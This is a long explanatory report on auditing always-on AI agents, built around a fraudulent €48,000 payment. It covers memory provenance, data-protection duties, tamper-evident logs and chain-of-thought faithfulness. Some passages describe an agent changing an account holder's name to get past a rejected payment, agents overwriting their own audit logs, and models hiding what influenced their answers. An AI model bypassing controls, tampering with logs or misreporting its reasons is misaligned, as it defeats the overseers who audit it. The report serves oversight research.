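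PROV is deliberately general, and researchers have extended it for particular uses. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) lists extensions for automated workflows, for people who steer those workflows, and for the training and evaluation of machine learning models. Earlier extensions for software agents predate workflows run by AI agents and lack the concepts needed to describe them. *PROV-AGENT* therefore adds an extension that records AI agents' interactions in the same record as the rest of the workflow.

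A provenance record shows what influenced an action, which may not be what justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on tracing agents, stresses this distinction and notes that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The record would correctly connect the phone note to the payment, but an auditor who mistook that connection for evidence would conclude that someone had checked the bank details. The review also found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance.

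While the agent is running, the harness uses provenance to label each piece of text with how far to trust it, how sensitive it is, or what it may authorise. It checks these labels before it carries out a tool call. The harness has to attach the labels itself, because a stranger can write "verified by accounts" in an email.

Trust labels are hard to assign to rewritten text. If a summary takes the lowest trust label among its sources, one stranger's email makes the whole summary untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on merged memories. It cut both forbidden and permitted actions to 5.1%, so it stopped the agent from doing much at all. A mailbox agent would face this problem daily. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

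Keeping the records takes little time or storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, most types of transfer took a median of 12 to 22 millionths of a second to record, and summaries took 82. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. Some checks take more computation, because only another model call can establish whether a reworded constraint still means the same thing. Partial records may be of limited use. They cite a study of agents sharing a database memory, in which the system blocked the measured leaks only once it recorded 75% to 90% of the lineage (the links from each item back to its sources).

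A company also has to store the original text. A record that points to a deleted email is of little help, so Shah and Kathrotia say that the company must keep any history that fed a memory for as long as the memory exists.

### Data protection duties

A company's bank details are not usually personal data, but the phone note could easily have named the clerk who supposedly took the call. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart would then apply to the note, even though a machine wrote it. Regulators began to address agents directly in early 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report in January that includes *Data protection and privacy risks*, and Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) followed with longer guidance in February. *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman,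 notes that the ICO report is not formal guidance. Both regulators hold the organisation responsible for what its agents do with personal data.

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose and not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. The ICO warns that organisations may be tempted to define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. It also expects that more capable agents could find new uses for old data by themselves. For example, the manufacturer's agent might note which clerks are slow to answer suppliers, and another agent might later use those notes in a staff appraisal. The AEPD recommends considering separate memory compartments for different purposes and, where necessary, for different cases and users. This would also help auditors, since a bad note could spread only within its compartment.

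The GDPR also requires most organisations to keep a record of processing activities, which lists the kinds of personal data they handle, the reasons, the recipients and, where possible, the time limits for deletion. AEPD says a company must update this record when an agent takes over a process, and check whether any of these details have changed. The manufacturer's record should therefore mention that its agent keeps notes about supplier contacts, but it would not contain the phone note itself. An auditor needs logs to find the note. AEPD treats logs as a "shadow memory" that also holds personal data, including data on accesses triggered by a scheduled event without a user's prompt.

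Accuracy is a particular problem for notes that an agent reads repeatedly. The ICO reports that people it consulted were concerned that one wrong memory, whether the agent picked it up or invented it, could affect many decisions. UK law counts data as inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", which clearly covers a note marked "confirmed by phone" when no call took place.

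Auditing and data protection conflict most directly over retention. The AEPD advises strict deletion deadlines, the removal of unused memories, and minimal logging in components that several processes share, such as the language model. An auditor would rather keep everything. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 workshop where 30 experts discussed this conflict. They suggested layered audit trails, restricted access to incident records, and different retention periods for routine data and for evidence that a regulator may need. These are directions for research that the workshop did not test.

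Part of the conflict goes away if memories expire. If the agent's notes last 90 days, the company needs to keep the source emails for about as long, plus the time an investigation requires. Merging notes can undermine this, because each merge creates an entry with a new date that still contains the old claim. A company could prevent that by giving each merged entry the earliest expiry date among its sources.

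Erasing data is even harder. AEPD says that an agent's memory and logs must be designed so that people can exercise their rights to see, correct and delete data about them. Suppose the clerk asks the manufacturer to delete the note that names her. Copies of its content may survive in a merged entry, a summary, a message to a sub-agent or a scheduled task. A search for her name would miss a version that says "someone in accounts confirmed". The manufacturer could follow the links in the transfer records from the note to everything derived from it, so these records are the best means of honouring her request, even though they seem to threaten privacy. Telling the agent to disregard the note would not be enough, because the data would still be stored.

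The company may be entitled to keep some of this material. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims, and a disputed payment of €48,000 could well fall under them. That would justify keeping the note in a restricted file for investigators, but not in the memory that the agent searches when a new email arrives.

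## What records are needed, and can they be trusted?

A company can keep every email and memory note and still be unable to tell whether a payment broke its rules. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes what a record must support before an auditor can reach a defensible finding. The paper represents the finding as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict (comply or violate), r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. Each part depends on a separate condition, and if any condition is not met, the finding is incomplete or untrustworthy.

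### Five conditions and ten measures

| Condition | What the auditor can establish | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all | Fidelity: the share of necessary fields present, averaged over the recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context | The share of the run's phases that the record shows | Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases |
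| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Decidability: the share of rules that the record can settle | Latency: the time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility | The average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is intact | Strength of protection, from level 0 to level 3 | The time it takes to verify the record |

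The relevant actions are those that rules might cover, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs to other agents. A company sets thresholds for seven of the ten measures (the other three describe speed and depth), and the system counts as auditable only if it meets all seven. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. For payments, a threshold below full coverage would be hard to defend, since the bank's statement lists every payment.

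### Twelve actions and nine log entries

Suppose the manufacturer's agent takes 12 relevant actions in one night, and the log contains 9 of them. It omits two emails to suppliers and the change of bank details because all three go through tools that don't write to it. Coverage is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

The auditor then checks how much the log contains about each of the nine. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists six fields that compliance guidance requires: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data it accessed and their classification, the operation, the result of any policy check, and a tamper-evident timestamp. The manufacturer's log is missing the authorising person in all nine cases, so it has 45 of the 54 required fields and its fidelity is 45 ÷ 54 = 0.83.

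This sounds respectable, but the average hides the fact that the same field is missing every time. If the nine gaps were scattered across different fields, the auditor could still check most rules for most actions. The company has five rules for its agent:

1. A person must approve every payment above €10,000.
2. A person must approve every change of bank details.
3. The agent must not pay into an account whose details changed in the past 24 hours.
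4. The agent's payments must not exceed €100,000 a day.
5. The agent must not open payroll data.

The log has no approval field, so nobody can use it to check rules 1 and 2. The other three rules use only fields that the log has, which gives a decidability of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is absent from every entry that could bear on the rule. Adding the approval field would make rules 1 and 2 decidable, but only for later actions.

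Rule 3 has a worse problem than a missing field, which would lead to a result of "undecidable". The log is missing an action, and that can lead to a wrong result that looks sound. It records the payment to the new account and its time, but not the change of bank details. A program that checks the log finds no recent change and wrongly reports that the agent complied. Rule 3 still counts as decidable, because the program reached a verdict. Rule 4 has the same weakness, since a missing payment would lower the day's total.

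The context may also be incomplete. Suppose the run had six phases, and in one of them the accounting system rejected the payment because the account holder's name didn't match. The agent then changed the name and tried again. If the log omits the rejected attempt, which took two steps, it covers five of the six phases (0.83) and has a gap burden of two steps. The auditor would see an ordinary payment and not know that the agent had bypassed a control. But a log might also show no rejected attempt because none occurred. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem whose solution may require the harness to mark where each phase begins and ends.

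The log is weakest on responsibility. The full chain behind each action has three links: the accounting or email tool, the agent, and the person who approved the standing instruction. The log records only the tool and the agent for nine of the 12 actions and no links for the other three, so no chain is complete and the average is (9 × 2) ÷ 12 = 1.5 links. A chatbot's log can end the chain with the user who typed the request, but an ambient system's log has to record the owner of the standing instruction instead.

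### What to record about each action

Designs for agent logs often assume that a user request exists. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes an audit trail that records an entry before an action, after it and when it fails, and links each action to the "triggering request". The entry before the action is useful because it survives if the harness crashes halfway through a payment. In an ambient system, the link should lead to the trigger and to the version of the standing instruction in force at the time.

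*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) says that run records should identify which model, tool descriptions, and controls (such as the approval step) were in use. Without these details, an auditor can't show that the agent that made a payment was the one the company had documented. The record also needs the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the amount and account number for a payment. An entry that reads only "payment made" would raise the coverage score but give the auditor almost no information.

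*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists further events to log, including incoming messages, events that the agent's gateway accepted or rejected, permission checks, memory updates and the use of credentials. Rejected events are particularly useful in an ambient system because they can show why the agent did nothing. *Separation of Duties* adds that each record should be made when the event happens, not reconstructed at the end of the workflow, which matters for an always-on agent because its work may have no clear end.

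### Hash chains and signatures

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. A level 1 log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't cryptographically linked. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same code. In a hash chain, the function computes each log entry's code from the entry and the previous code: hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its code and H is the hash function. If someone changes €48,000 to €4,800 in entry 5, the entry no longer matches its code. If they replace that code, the code for entry 6 no longer matches.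 To hide the edit, they have to recompute every code from entry 5 onwards.

Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain. Signatures make this harder, because an intruder without the private key can't sign the rebuilt chain. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, so an outside auditor can verify the log without relying on the company's systems.

However, the company holds the key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again. It could also delete the last few entries, leaving a shorter but valid chain. An outside party, such as an audit firm, can detect either change if it regularly receives the latest code, known as a checkpoint, because a rewritten or shortened log would not match it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that stores its checkpoints on a blockchain, a shared ledger with copies held by many parties.

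A company can't add this protection retroactively. If it first signs its log in March, the signature doesn't rule out changes made in February.

Some systems use a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains for the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the software supplies only one hash for each level of the tree. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports a proof of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. Checking the same entry in a chain could mean working through thousands of others.

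### Events that never reached the log

These methods protect only the entries that were logged. If the harness never logs a payment, the chain still has no broken link and every signature is still valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

Zhao proves that no check of the agent's own log can establish whether the log omits an unapproved action. Two nights could produce identical logs even though the agent acted differently. On the first night, the agent made only the payments in the log, all of which a person had approved. On the second, it also made an unapproved payment that the harness did not log. A procedure that reads only the log must give the same answer for both nights. "Compliant" would be wrong for the second night and "violation" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe answer is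 "undecidable". Signatures don't change this, because they are valid on both nights.

In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log outside the harness detected all 28. The test was small and the faults were artificial, but the hash chain's failure to detect omissions is what the proof would lead one to expect.

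The remedy is a second record that the agent and its operators don't write. The manufacturer already has several. Its bank lists the payments, its mail server lists the emails, and its accounting system may log changes to supplier records. An auditor should compare these with the agent's log in both directions. A payment that appears only in the bank's records indicates an omission, and one that appears only in the agent's log may indicate a fabrication. In the example of the 12 actions, this comparison would reveal the three missing actions, which an auditor with only the agent's log would have no reason to suspect.

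Shared accounts can make it harder to check an agent's log against other systems' records. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the third explanation.

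Memory notes are harder to check because saving one has no immediate effect outside the harness. The manufacturer would have to keep its agent's notes in a separate database with its own log to have independent evidence of them. The transfer records that Shah and Kathrotia propose would contain the right details about each note, but the harness would still write those records.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

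The agent should at least be unable to write to its own audit log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that most agents use a simple log file, which malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. An attacker who takes over such an agent could erase the evidence of the attack. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

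Zhang built a version of this for agents on personal computers. A small trusted program, the kernel, stands between the agent and whatever the agent can change. The agent submits each action to the kernel, which checks its permissions and records the action in a log stored as a Merkle tree. Some actions also wait for a person's approval. The agent can't edit the log or complete a controlled action without creating an entry.

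The design doesn't protect the log from the computer's administrator, who can stop the kernel, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Zhang proposes protected hardware and outside checkpoints as future work. Without these protections, the log is good evidence about the agent but much weaker evidence about the people who run it. After a disputed payment, an auditor may have more reason to doubt those people than the software.

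### Approvals given in advance

Independent records matter for approvals as well as actions. In Zhao's invented case, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user apparently clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The agent's own interface recorded that click. Company policy requires a grant, a permission that a person approves beforehand and a separate authorisation server issues and records. The server's log is complete and contains no grant for this email, so the company's claim that a person approves every external email is false.

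One email without a matching grant is enough to disprove the claim that every email had one, whereas proving the claim would require an independent record of every email and a matching grant for each. If the server had lost its log for the hour in which the email was sent, the right answer would be "undecidable", because a missing record of a grant doesn't show that the grant never existed. The lost log would be a separate record-keeping failure.

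Grants suit ambient systems because nobody has to be awake to approve an action at 02:10. Under the policy in Zhao's case, one grant can cover several documents for one recipient, but it must name the recipient and identify each document. Similarly, a clerk at the manufacturer could approve a list of 40 invoices each month, with their amounts and account numbers, and the payment system would refuse anything not on the list. The €48,000 payment would have failed because no clerk had approved the new account. Each log entry could also point to a grant, which would fill the missing approval field and make rule 1 decidable.

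An approval record shows that someone approved a list of payments, but not that they read it. A clerk who approves 40 invoices in ten seconds leaves the same record as one who checks every account number. Requiring separate approval for each payment might not help much, since people who face a constant stream of requests may agree to them without checking.

### How strong is the evidence?

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of results. The first comes from Agent Audit, a program that inspects an agent's code without running it. It reported 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 of the problems critical, but placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

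These findings concern security and don't measure whether anyone could audit the projects. The argument for using them is that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which seems reasonable, but a project could have insecure tools and an excellent log, or the reverse. The 617 findings may also include many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, it classed 615 of its 680 raw findings as probable false positives. Many of these reflected deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the proportion may differ for the six projects. Still, the 617 findings are better evidence of poor security habits than of a specific number of faults.

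Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would not notice this, since a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

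Aegis provides convincing evidence that it is practical for a company to check and log every tool call. Its evidence on security is weaker, because real attackers would adapt to the filter. Aegis records which component made a call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it, so it wouldn't fix the manufacturer's score on responsibility.

The third set concerns recovering information when logs are missing. Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, examined only open-source systems, and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their five conditions therefore work better as a checklist than as a tested standard. They provide a checklist called an Auditability Card, which has a question on each condition and a sixth on what happens when logs are missing. For Aegis, they answer the sixth question by saying that it has no built-in means of recovery.

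### Recovering information without logs

Agents' text often ends up in reports or emails, separated from any log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can still work out which agent wrote which part. The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly changes how likely the model is to choose each word. The changes are too small for a reader to notice, but they form a statistical pattern.

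An auditor who has the keys moves a window of w tokens (words or parts of words) along the text. For each agent a, the auditor calculates the average score f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a) over the tokens in the window starting at t, where xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits that agent's pattern. The agent with the highest score is the likely author, and a shift in the scores indicates where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

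With four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone reached at most about 32%, and two existing watermarking methods reached 74.4% to 84.2%. The new method's advantage was larger for recovering the order in which agents contributed.

The researchers used the method to help trace failures in Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs. When they removed the agents' names from the logs, standard methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4.2% of cases. With the hidden patterns, this rose to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were present. The patterns helped much less in finding the responsible step, which the methods identified in 4.5% to 14.7% of cases, up from 3.2% to 10.3%.

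For an ambient system, this is a limited fallback. The company has to build the patterns in before anything goes wrong, and it needs control over how the model chooses words, which a customer of a commercial model may not have. Extensive rewriting weakens the patterns, so they might not survive when an agent merges its notes. The study didn't cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge them. The main limitation is that the method identifies who wrote a text, and the manufacturer already knows that its agent wrote the phone note. Records from the bank and the mail server would be far more useful, because the method can't recover a missing approval or an unlogged payment.

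### Technical standards for logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for collecting data about running software. It represents a run as a set of nested spans, each covering one piece of work, such as a model or tool call. In their review of studies on agent logs, Wang and colleagues describe systems that use it to connect the activities of workflows, agents, models and tools. This would help an auditor follow the manufacturer's email from the mailbox agent to a payments agent, if both agents pass on the same trace identifier.

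Wang and colleagues warn that a common format doesn't guarantee a common meaning. One product might record "approved" when a person clicks a button, and another when an automatic check succeeds. A standard format also doesn't prevent anyone from altering or omitting entries, so a company can use OpenTelemetry and still have a level 0 log.

Formal standards are less settled. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, had reached the final-draft stage by 28 August 2026. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, is part of a wider framework for trustworthy AI and was awaiting approval at the end of September. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk systems.

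The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working draft, known as AIMS, on managing agents' identities and permissions. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. Zhao points out that these fields include the action an agent requested but not that action's arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. If a log held only these fields, an auditor could see that the manufacturer's agent had asked to make a payment, but not where the money went. A separate IETF draft defines a hash-chained format for agent logs. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which presents a rival design, notes that this draft has no way to selectively disclose individual entries and that nobody has evaluated it.

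NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no set place for describing an approval step. Zhao could not read the ISO or European texts, but found that none of the available drafts specifies which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Zhao proposes that standards require a second writer for every class of consequential action. A company can adopt this without waiting for a standard. Before it claims that "a person approves every payment", it can write down the exact policy, the period, the records that would prove the claim, who writes each record, and how to decide the result.

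### Privacy and cost

Recording an action or a transfer of text takes very little computing time. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 millionths of a second to add an entry to a hash chain. Zhang's kernel took under 1.3 milliseconds for a whole action, including permission checks. Aegis took longer, mainly because it also sent each call to a separate service and scanned it for risks. Volume could be a greater problem. The kernel handled about 400 actions per second, and a busy event feed could trigger more than that at once. *Separation of Duties* therefore raises the question of whether a log stays complete under real load. When a log can't keep up, the harness must either delay the agent or let it act without a record, and for payments it should delay the agent.

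The larger burdens are staff time and the risk to privacy. Someone has to run the second system, compare the records and investigate the differences. A complete log may also contain the agent's task, its intermediate reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access credentials. *Authorization Architectures* calls such a log a high-value target. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent, whose mistakes could be catastrophic and whose audit trail could contain intimate details about patients.

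The simplest remedy is to record less. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields that the company's rules need. To check that a payment matched its grant, for example, the payment system needs the amount and account number but not the supplier's correspondence. But the company then has to predict what auditors will ask. If it later adopts a rule that depends on a field it didn't keep, auditors won't be able to tell whether any earlier action complied. A sensible compromise would be to keep a small set of fields about every action for years, and the full text for a shorter period.

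Encryption lets a company keep more data without showing all of it to an auditor. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and allows the company to disclose events individually. An auditor investigating the €48,000 payment could read only the entries about that supplier. With a Merkle tree, the company can prove that each disclosed entry belongs to the log without handing over the rest. But the company would still choose which entries to disclose, so the auditor would need an independent list of relevant events, such as the bank's, to notice a missing one.

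Storing a hash in place of the data can also help. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway records the hash of each attachment, which is enough to confirm that the agent sent the document a person had approved. Hashing doesn't protect short, predictable data such as phone numbers well, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Differential privacy, which *Authorization Architectures* also mentions, adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about one person. It could suit a monthly report on thousands of runs, but an auditor can't reconstruct a single payment from noisy figures.

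Tamper-evident logs also make it harder to honour a deletion request like the clerk's, because removing her name from an old entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing personal details separately and logging only a hash of them combined with a random number. When it deletes the details and the random number, the chain remains valid and the leftover hash reveals nothing useful about her. The auditor can still see that an entry was made and when, but can no longer read it.

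Jenkins and colleagues propose testing all such remedies by whether developers, companies, regulators, courts and the people affected can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing personal information irrelevant to those questions. A court deciding who must bear the €48,000 loss may need to read the full phone note. The supplier probably needs to know only when its bank details were changed and who, if anyone, approved the change.

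## Can anyone explain why the system acted?

Complete records would show that the model received the phone note before it changed the bank details and paid the €48,000, but not that the note caused it to do so. The model also read the email, the standing instruction and the supplier's entry in the accounts, and it might have paid without the note.

People who ask why the agent paid may also want different explanations. An engineer wants to know what caused the payment, while the real supplier, still waiting for its money, wants to know how the company justifies that payment.

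### Four kinds of explanation

A causal account lists the trigger, data and permissions that led to an action. For example, at 02:10 a stranger's email started a run, the harness retrieved a merged note that no longer identified its source, and the agent had permission to edit bank records and make payments. This account would show how a stranger's claim led to a payment and which controls could have stopped it. An account based only on records would not show which of the model's inputs influenced the action.

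The model's stated reasons are whatever it writes about its own decision. Before the tool call, it might have written that it could update the record because someone had confirmed the change by phone. That would show only that the model wrote this sentence before making the payment. An answer it gives when questioned the next morning is even weaker evidence. The model retains nothing from the run beyond what the harness stored, so its answer would be an interpretation of the same log the auditor has.

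In a counterfactual replay, an investigator runs the event again on a copy of the system with one input changed, such as a note removed. If the agent reliably pays when the note is present and doesn't pay when it is removed, the payment depended on the note. The test can't show whether the agent should have relied on it.

The company owes a justification to someone its action has harmed. The justification states the rule the company applied, the facts, and why they warranted the result. Here the company probably can't defend the payment, because its policy required a phone call that nobody made. Logs can supply the facts, but a person has to decide whether to stand by the result.

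### Hidden hints

Stated reasons are the easiest of these explanations to obtain, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what influenced the model. A common test is to plant a hint and check whether the chain of thought mentions that the model used it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. They examined only cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. They then used another model to judge whether the reasoning described the cue's effect. Merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

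DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems in writing), described the cue's influence in 59% of cases. A non-reasoning model built on the same base did so in 7%. Two other reasoning models scored 47% and 68%, while no non-reasoning model exceeded 13%. Training may explain the difference, since R1's training mainly rewarded correct answers, whereas older methods also rewarded reasoning that people or other models rated highly. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward system, it preferred responses that hid the cue's influence.

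One of their cues resembles the phone note. The researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had given it earlier, then asked the model to reconsider. The three reasoning models acknowledged its influence in 10%, 6% and 0% of cases. Exam questions differ greatly from bank records, but the result suggests that models may be particularly bad at reporting the influence of text presented as their own.

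Newer models do better on average, but their results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test in March on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of answer-changing hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

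A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that stores only its agent's final answers would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements.

### Hints that arrive through tools

Ambient systems receive most of their information through tools, which seems to make their stated reasons less reliable. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions that different people might want answered differently, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also told the models about the user's preferences, putting the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. They counted an answer only if it took a side and the same model had not taken one without that information.

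When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to disclose that they had tailored it if the text came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less likely to disclose the tailoring when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Both findings are relevant to a system that reads a supplier mailbox, because it receives raw emails through a tool.

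Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact did not reliably fix the problem. It narrowed the difference between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models more often followed the user's message without disclosing it. The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts to detect tailored answers. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning did not detectably help it when the preference had come through a tool.

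These tests cover opinions and exam questions. A company using a closed commercial model can't assume the same rates apply. Still, the direction of the tool result was the same in every model, so an auditor has good reason to be more sceptical of an ambient agent's stated reasons than of a chatbot's.

### From reasoning to action

A model could also state its reasons honestly and then do something else. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with poker, where a player can compare the estimated chance of winning with the price of staying in. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its decision on a separate line, its action contradicted that line only 0.7% of the time. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", gave a figure of 26.4%, largely because it also matched options the model had mentioned and rejected.

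The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In a separate run, Haiku had to state its estimates and the rule before deciding. In about a third of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, the model gave plausible estimates and a correct rule but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but the hand seemed marginal, so it only matched the bet. All but one of the 218 errors of this kind were too cautious. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

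A decision line in a fixed format is a good guide to what the agent meant to do, and a program can check whether the decision follows from the stated rule. If an agent writes that payments above €10,000 need approval and then pays €48,000 without one, an auditor can see the fault without speculating about the agent's inner workings.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which stated reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it would struggle to reconcile forty invoices without written working. That working therefore probably deserves more trust than the model's account of why it believed a sender. Even then, an error in the working may not have caused the result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made a mistake in a written step and corrected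 it without saying so.

A stated reason is best treated as a claim to test. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a computer game that supposedly made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. The paper's method removes the factor named in the explanation, runs the agent again, and rejects the explanation if the action stays the same. This can wrongly reject an explanation when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the action. The manufacturer's agent might have relied on the note even if the email alone would have convinced it to pay.

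### Running the night again

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) distinguishes two procedures called replay. The first reconstructs the recorded events and the states they produced, which doesn't require the model to generate the same words again. The second starts from a frozen state, changes one declared factor and lets the agent continue. Only the second can test a claim about cause, and it still needs controls and repeated runs.

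An auditor at the manufacturer would restore the mailbox, accounts and agent memory as they stood at 02:10, replace the payment tool with a simulation, and change the note. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish four kinds of change, and each would answer a different question about the payment:

- Restoring the original wording, "Sender says change of bank details confirmed by phone", tests whether the nightly merge did the damage.
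- Keeping the merged wording but labelling it as text from an outside email tests whether the apparent source mattered.
- Substituting a harmless note of the same length tests whether this note's content mattered, or whether any note would have done.
- Adding the phone note to a run that never had one tests whether it can cause a payment elsewhere.

Whether a model corrects a wrong claim can depend heavily on where the claim appears to come from. In a study of maths and logic problems that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and attributed them, word for word, to a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

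Such a replay can go wrong because the model's output varies, even at a setting that always selects the most likely word. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different texts. All matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The server's workload affects how it groups requests for processing, which slightly changes the arithmetic. The variation disappeared when the company used software that gives the same result regardless of how the server groups requests.

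The agent's surroundings also change after it acts. By the morning, the accounts hold the new bank details, and the agent may have saved a note about a successful payment. A snapshot taken at the time solves most of this problem, but it can omit something important without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

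That experiment did not involve a language model, and the task's final result never changed, so its practical importance is uncertain. It does show that an auditor should compare a restored copy with the original run, because agreement between copies is weak evidence that they match the original.

The model may also be gone. IBM warns that auditors can ask about an automated action up to 12 months later, when the company may have replaced both the agent and the model. A replay on the new model would not be evidence about the one that acted. A company that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy, but one that rents a commercial model depends on the provider to keep it available. A company that rents its model should therefore run the replays for a serious incident within days, before an auditor asks for them.

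### What to store for a replay

A usable replay needs more than the ordinary action record. Mahale's requirements start with the exact inputs and outputs of every step, along with the outside data each tool read and when it read it. For the payment, that data includes the supplier's old bank details, which the accounting system may since have overwritten.

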